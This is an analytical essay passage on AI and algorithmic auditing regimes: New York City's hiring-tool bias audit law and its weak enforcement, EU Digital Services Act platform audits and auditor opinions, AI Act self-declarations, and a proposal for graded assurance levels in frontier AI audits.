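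An employer can also decide that the law doesn't apply to it. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule human judgement. Suppose an employer bases half of each decision on the software's score and half on an interview. Neither criterion outweighs the other, so the employer can argue that it needs no audit, even if thousands of rejections depend on the score. So outsiders who find no audit on a company's website can't tell whether the company is breaking the law, isn't covered by it or uses no such tool.

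### What employers and vendors published

Two months after enforcement began in July 2023, Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, could find public audit results from only five companies, even with tips from lawyers and auditors.

Vendors arranged many of the audits, and employers can share an audit that includes their data. Bloomberg Government's *Workplace AI Vendors, Employers Rush to Set Bias Auditing Bar* names HireVue and its competitor Harver among the vendors that arranged audits. In January 2023, HireVue hired the consultancy DCI for this work, according to HireVue (2023). Frida Polli, formerly of pymetrics and by then at Harver, argued that one change to a vendor's algorithm affects all of its clients.

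A shared audit is cheaper, but it can hide the results at a particular employer. Suppose ten employers use the same tool, and each has 100 male and 100 female applicants. Nine of them select 40 men and 40 women, while the tenth selects 40 men and 20 women. Across all ten, 400 of 1,000 men and 380 of 1,000 women are selected, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.95 in the shared audit. The tenth employer can post that figure although its own ratio is 0.5.

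Some published audits give verdicts even though the law requires only numbers. The audit firm BABL AI audited a Harver product under the city's law, and its *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025) includes a letter of assurance with a formal opinion. The introduction refers to "our tools", so Harver presumably wrote it. It states that the findings show compliance with the audit requirements, "ensuring that our tools are fair and unbiased". The findings can't ensure that, because a tool with any impact ratio could meet those requirements. This is also audit washing, and it is harder to excuse than HireVue's because the conclusion doesn't follow from the kind of audit the law requires.

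Auditors do not agree on what the job involves. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes a project in which researchers interviewed 17 practitioners about auditing under the New York law. The researchers found wide disagreement over who counts as a legitimate auditor, and identified four auditor roles with different services. They recommended that policymakers who copy the law use clearer definitions and metrics. Even a simple ratio can mean different things if auditors choose different data or disagree about how closely they may work with the client.

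### The Comptroller's audit

The city department responsible for enforcing the law relied mainly on complaints. In a December 2025 report, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective".

The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. They work for DCI, which sells such audits and benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main figures.

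Those 17 potential violations don't show that about half of the companies broke the law, because they are unproven and one company may account for more than one. More importantly, all 32 companies had published an audit and had already been listed by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. The review could therefore find faults in published audits, but it could not identify employers that had failed to publish a required one.

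Complaints were unlikely to fill this gap. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. A more basic problem is that applicants who receive no notice usually don't know that software assessed them, so the employers that ignore the law most completely are the least likely to attract a complaint.

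The department replied that limited resources had led it to depend on complaints and that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though it would see little evidence if it rarely looked for violations. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to handle complaints better, consult the city's technology office and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so few, to set up other ways of finding violations or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

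Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, describes the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection as having a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a division for research and data analysis. Algorithmic decisions are one of Levine's early priorities, and the firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The rules on hiring audits have apparently stayed the same. In August 2026 the department's page still gave July 2023 as the date when enforcement "will begin".

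### Do metrics work without a verdict?

Employers in New York could decide for themselves whether the law covered them, and the city seldom checked. New York's record therefore doesn't show that publishing metrics without a pass mark fails. Employers could have avoided a minimum ratio of 0.8 just as easily, and those with bad results might have had even more reason to decide that their tools fell outside the law.

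Leaving out the threshold did not remove companies' fear of a verdict, because anyone, including a rejected applicant's lawyer, can compare a published ratio with four-fifths. O'Neil told The Markup that she most often lost potential clients because their lawyers worried an audit would find a problem that the company couldn't fix and could no longer claim not to know about. Fines of up to $1,500 a day for each violation do little to offset that worry if the city rarely imposes them.

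The published ratios are also a poor guide to the tools in use, because employers with good results have less reason to hide them. Suppose the law covers 1,000 employers and 400 of them have a ratio below 0.8. If 2 per cent of those 400 publish, and 8 per cent of the other 600 do, the public will see 8 bad results and 48 good ones. About 14 per cent of the published ratios will be below 0.8, although the true figure for all employers is 40 per cent. Researchers can't correct for this unless they know how much more likely employers with good results were to publish.

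For the same reason, we can't yet tell from New York whether publishing the numbers prompts employers to discuss or improve their tools. To find out, we would need results from the same tools over several years and records of what employers changed and why. The city could get closer to an answer by requiring every large employer to file either its audit or a short explanation of why it doesn't need one. Officials could then check a random sample of both groups, including employers that no applicant has complained about.

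## What happens when the law requires an auditor's opinion?

New York's law makes employers publish ratios but doesn't require anyone to draw a conclusion from them. By contrast, Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor at least once a year, and the auditor must state in fixed wording whether the company complied with the Act.

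### Who needs an audit, and what counts as evidence

The requirement covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists services from Meta, Google, X and TikTok, along with Booking.com, Zalando and several pornography sites. In August 2026 the European Commission added Roblox, Reddit and ChatGPT, classing ChatGPT as a search engine. All three have until the end of December to comply, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. The first audit period starts four months after the Commission notifies the company, and the auditor must finish the report within a year of that start. ChatGPT's first report should therefore be complete by about the end of 2027.

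Some of the duties are precise, such as telling people who report illegal content what the platform decided. Others are vague, such as identifying and reducing "systemic risks" from the companies' services, including risks to elections, public health, fundamental rights and children. Many of these risks depend on the algorithms that choose what people see. As with fairness in hiring software, somebody has to turn these broad aims into something an auditor can check.

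The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the procedure. A company must give its auditor access to all the data the audit requires, including personal data, and to its staff, premises and testing environments. Evidence can come from documents, databases, interviews or tests. For algorithms, the Commission suggests running tests in simulated environments, collecting data from the live service and trying to make the system fail. The auditor needs "reasonable assurance", meaning high but not absolute confidence in the conclusion.

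### Three opinions

The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty and then gives an overall opinion, using the same three labels:

- Positive: the company complied.
- Positive with comments: the company complied, but the auditor suggests improvements, for instance to its internal controls.
- Negative: the company did not comply.

If the opinion is not positive, the auditor also recommends specific measures. The company can decline to take them, but it has to explain why in a published reply.

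The middle label, "positive with comments", can hide a disagreement about the standard. Platforms must handle users' complaints in a "timely" manner, which Facebook defined as within 72 hours. Under the Commission's rules, auditors should base their criteria on benchmarks such as this one, so a company can influence the standard its auditor uses. If an auditor found that Facebook met its deadline but thought 72 hours was too long, the right conclusion would be "positive with comments".

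Holznagel (2025) argues in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that the Digital Services Act requires auditors to assess compliance with the law, not with a company's interpretation of it. On this reading, the auditor can use the company's measurements but still has to decide what "timely" means.

### The first two rounds

Companies published the first round of reports in late 2024 and the second a year later. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares them. KPMG audits some of the platforms, so it is partly summarising its own work.

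| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published report | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinions | 16 | 19 |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Conclusions on single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions look much worse than the conclusions on single duties because one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If a service has 50 duties and an independent 6 per cent chance of failing each one, its chance of failing at least one is 1 − 0.94⁵⁰, or about 95 per cent. As with any verdict based on the lowest score, the overall opinion is negative whether the service fails one minor duty or a dozen duties.

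Auditors also disagreed about what an overall opinion should cover. In 2025, Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion because the Commission had so many investigations open. X's auditor reached no negative conclusion on any single duty, but gave a negative overall opinion because X was also under investigation. Outsiders can't compare companies by their overall opinions if open investigations lead to a negative opinion for one and no opinion for another.

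The fall in negative conclusions from 11 to 6 per cent is also hard to interpret, partly because four services were new in 2025. The percentages also appear to exclude duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion, since they add up to 100 without them. The share of negative conclusions could therefore fall if one auditor finds a breach and the next declines to judge, even if the company has changed nothing.

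The way conclusions are counted also affects the ranking. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* notes that Wikipedia's was the only 2024 report without a negative conclusion. In 2025, Wikipedia's report had the highest share of negative conclusions. Its auditor had given one conclusion for each article of the Act, and KPMG counted that conclusion once for every duty in the article, so a single failure could be counted several times.

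### How auditors judged vague duties

KPMG's figures for 2025 show how differently auditors treated precise and vague duties:

| Duty | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people who report content what the platform decided and how to challenge it | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Keep the documents behind the risk assessment | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Identify and assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
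| Take measures to reduce those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Auditors can easily establish whether a company sent a notice or kept a document. They found many failures involving notices and few involving documents. On systemic risk, they mostly either passed the company, often with comments, or reached no conclusion.

Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 reports from the first round and found that auditors had largely checked procedures. For instance, a platform must assess the risks before launching any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on them, and at least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies about when to do this. They didn't suggest that the company should have assessed a particular feature, because that would have required them to say what makes an impact critical.

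Holznagel found the same caution in the audit of Facebook by the accounting firm EY. EY used the law's wording as its criteria and added Facebook's own definitions where they existed. The contract stated that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation, and Holznagel found no instance of EY telling Facebook that a definition was inadequate.

An auditor that hasn't worked out what the law requires can overlook a possible breach. Large platforms have to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Campaigners had complained that Facebook and Instagram didn't save a user's choice of such a feed. EY, the auditor, didn't mention the problem. It had never worked out whether the law requires the choice to last, so it had no reason to test whether it did.

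Auditors were even more reluctant to judge algorithms. In its report on YouTube, EY compared the recommendation system's documentation and code with what YouTube had published about it. But EY said it gave no opinion "on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and KPMG and Deloitte included similar disclaimers in reports on other platforms. Readers could easily mistake a positive conclusion on systemic risk for a judgment of the recommendation algorithm.

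Researchers found inconsistencies on narrower duties too. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how auditors assessed the tools that influencers use to label paid content on eight platforms. All eight passed, though their auditors interpreted the duty differently and some checked it more rigorously than others. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) examined 19 reports and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency practices.

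In the auditors' defence, the law was new and nobody had agreed on benchmarks, so a private firm that set its own would have been deciding what the law required. Holznagel replies that different interpretations can be useful, much as lower courts may disagree before a consensus forms. FTI Consulting went further than other auditors when it audited X in the first round. It applied readability tests to judge whether X's terms were in clear language, and disclosed the benchmark it used.

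Regulators can also supply the missing standard. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting children online. Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that most companies now compare their procedures with these guidelines. This gives auditors a benchmark that the company did not write.

### What a negative opinion leads to

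FTI was the only auditor in the first round to give negative conclusions on systemic risk. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but did not produce it. X then refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the law was unclear and that the Commission, which was already investigating, might disagree with FTI.

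For the second round, X replaced FTI with BDO, which gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was investigating. BDO was following guidance from an industry group that also includes EY, KPMG and Deloitte. For the same reason, auditors in the first round had declined to give opinions on systemic risk at AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

The auditors argue that the Commission may have evidence they haven't seen. Holznagel finds no basis for this in Article 37 and points out that EY had described Facebook as fully cooperative. An auditor could base the opinion on the available evidence and state that the Commission might know more. Albert suspects that auditors fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. Under the guidance, auditors give no opinion where there is already reason to suspect a breach.

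Changing auditors is not improper in itself, and some EU rules on other kinds of audit require it. Of the 19 services audited in both rounds, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. But X's decision shows that a company can replace a critical auditor with one whose professional group has announced in advance when its members will withhold judgement.

In the 2026 round, which was still incomplete on 1 December, FTI found Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year running. The company again refused to check ages across the whole site, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. FTI rejected the argument. The two negative conclusions did not change the company's policy, but they made it publicly defend a trade-off between children's safety and adults' privacy.

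A negative opinion carries no penalty of its own. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal website, the Commission and other authorities can take the audit results into account when they supervise a company. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover, but only after making its own findings. By January 2026 it had sent 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations. It had closed three of the investigations, two with binding commitments and one with a €120 million fine, imposed on X in December 2025 for breaching transparency duties. The Commission has since fined AliExpress €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit goods.

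Between the rounds, negative conclusions on the duties specific to recommendation systems fell from 13–25 per cent to none, but those on notifying people who report content rose from 15 to 43 per cent. Companies were also responding to the Commission and to public pressure, so we can't tell from the figures how much of any improvement was due to the audits.

### Conformity under the AI Act

The hiring software would not need a DSA audit, since its vendor doesn't run a very large platform. If the vendor sold the software in the EU, it would fall under the AI Act, which classes hiring systems as high-risk. The vendor would have to manage risks, check its data, keep technical documentation and logs, and give users adequate information. It would then sign a declaration that the system conforms to the Act, register the system in an EU database and add the CE mark, which shows that a product conforms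 to EU rules.

The final Act, like the proposal for which *capAI* supplied a procedure, lets most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves, including vendors of hiring software. Biometric systems are the main exception on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and even their providers can often avoid an outside assessment by fully applying recognised technical standards. *Can AI be Auditable?* therefore overstates the role of "notified bodies", independent organisations that member states designate, when it describes them as evaluating high-risk systems in fields such as hiring and education.

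These standards also matter to other providers, because a system that meets them counts as conforming to the requirements they cover. The Act took effect on 1 August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. Those for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay because the standards were late.

For most high-risk systems, then, the provider itself signs the verdict. A DSA auditor may be too cautious, but the public can at least read the report and criticise it, as Holznagel did. A job applicant can see the CE mark on hiring software, but not how the vendor tested it for bias.

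A positive DSA opinion means the auditor believes a company met its legal duties during a certain period. In a declaration under the AI Act, the provider claims to have met the Act's requirements. Neither kind of verdict certifies that a system is ethical. Scott and Jahangir also point out that the DSA documents don't show whether the platforms are keeping their users safe.

### Comfort or control?

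Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, argued in the 1990s that audits can produce comfort in place of control. He called auditing "an active process of making things auditable". An auditor can't watch everything an organisation does, so the organisation creates records and internal controls for the auditor to check. If these are in order, managers and the public feel reassured, even if nobody has examined the activity itself.

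In the first year of DSA audits, auditors gave 16 of 19 services a negative overall opinion, which doesn't fit well with the thesis that auditing produces only comfort. Auditors repeatedly reported that companies sent notices late or left out information that the law required.

The thesis fits the audits of systemic risk much better. Auditors checked whether companies had documented their methods and often recommended more documentation. In 2025 KPMG found that the companies' procedures for assessing risk had matured, while auditors still wanted more formal records. A platform could follow this advice and receive a better opinion the next year without changing its recommendation algorithm.

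However, making something auditable can also expose it to criticism. The reports revealed that Facebook suspends users for "frequently" posting clearly illegal content only after seven infringements in a year, and that the first suspension lasts 24 hours. Holznagel thinks this is surprisingly lenient. Nobody outside the company could have challenged the seven-infringement threshold before it was public. The audit exposed a value embedded in the system, which is one of the purposes Mökander and Floridi give for metrics.

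Researchers could test whether better opinions reflect better control by measuring what happens to users. They might send each platform 1,000 reports of illegal content, time the replies and check whether platforms with better opinions responded faster. Testers did something similar under an earlier German law, but Holznagel saw no sign of such broad testing in the first DSA audits. An AI Act declaration would need this kind of check even more, because usually no outside auditor has examined the system first.

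### Grading the assurance

Some of this false comfort arises because a verdict doesn't indicate how thoroughly the auditor looked. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose to grade that separately when auditing companies that build the most capable AI models. Their auditors would verify a company's claims about safety and security and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and best practice in the industry. They define four "AI Assurance Levels":

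- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier developers.
- AAL-2 requires more access to confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. It is their near-term goal for the leading developers.
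- AAL-3 and AAL-4 require the auditor to take still less for granted. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to affect the findings. Neither level is technically feasible yet.

The level indicates how much confidence readers can have in a finding, not how safe the company is. One company could fail an audit at AAL-1 while another passed at AAL-2. DSA audits have no such levels. Every conclusion is supposed to rest on reasonable assurance, but KPMG found that auditors tested the same duties in different ways and didn't always disclose how.

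Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to define their own metrics and criteria instead of only confirming the ones a company has chosen. At present, developers can also influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments. An independent auditor could check that a test is valid, resembles real use and is hard to game. Under the Commission's approach, by contrast, the auditor starts from the company's benchmarks.

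If every auditor chooses different metrics, outsiders will find it harder to compare companies. Brundage and colleagues partly address this with standard procedures and report formats that still let auditors choose specific methods. Regulators could also require a few common metrics and let auditors add others. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

Several of their other proposals address weaknesses in the DSA audits. Standard contract terms would make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and a new body would supervise the auditors. Findings would expire once the assumptions behind them no longer held. A DSA report covers a past period, and a platform may have changed its algorithm by the time anyone reads the report.

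Many of the authors work for organisations that evaluate or research AI, and some of those organisations could gain work from such audits. The proposal also covers only safety and security, so even an AAL-4 audit of a language model's developer might reveal little about whether hiring software built on that model treats carers fairly.

### How many audit methods are in use?

Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 documents on AI auditing and found that 65.5 per cent proposed or outlined an approach rather than applying an existing one. More than half didn't specify who the auditor was, and nearly three-quarters took an internal approach to auditing. Fewer than 5 per cent referred to an established standard or certification.

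The review covers only audits of how an AI system's parts work together or how the system fits its surroundings, so these percentages don't describe AI auditing as a whole. Davis and colleagues searched the literature in November 2024, just as the first DSA reports were coming out. The DSA has since produced dozens of audits with a named external auditor and a formal opinion, but the literature they searched contained few tested methods for auditing a whole AI system.

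Davis and colleagues also counted the types of output the audits were meant to produce. Quantitative metrics appeared in 53.4 per cent of the documents, pass-or-fail or similar categorical results in 34.5 per cent, and sets of questions in 17.2 per cent. They found that questions mostly helped people explore possible risks, while metrics and categorical results helped them decide whether a risk was real and serious enough to act on. The average audit produced three types of output, so many of these methods would give an organisation more than a verdict.
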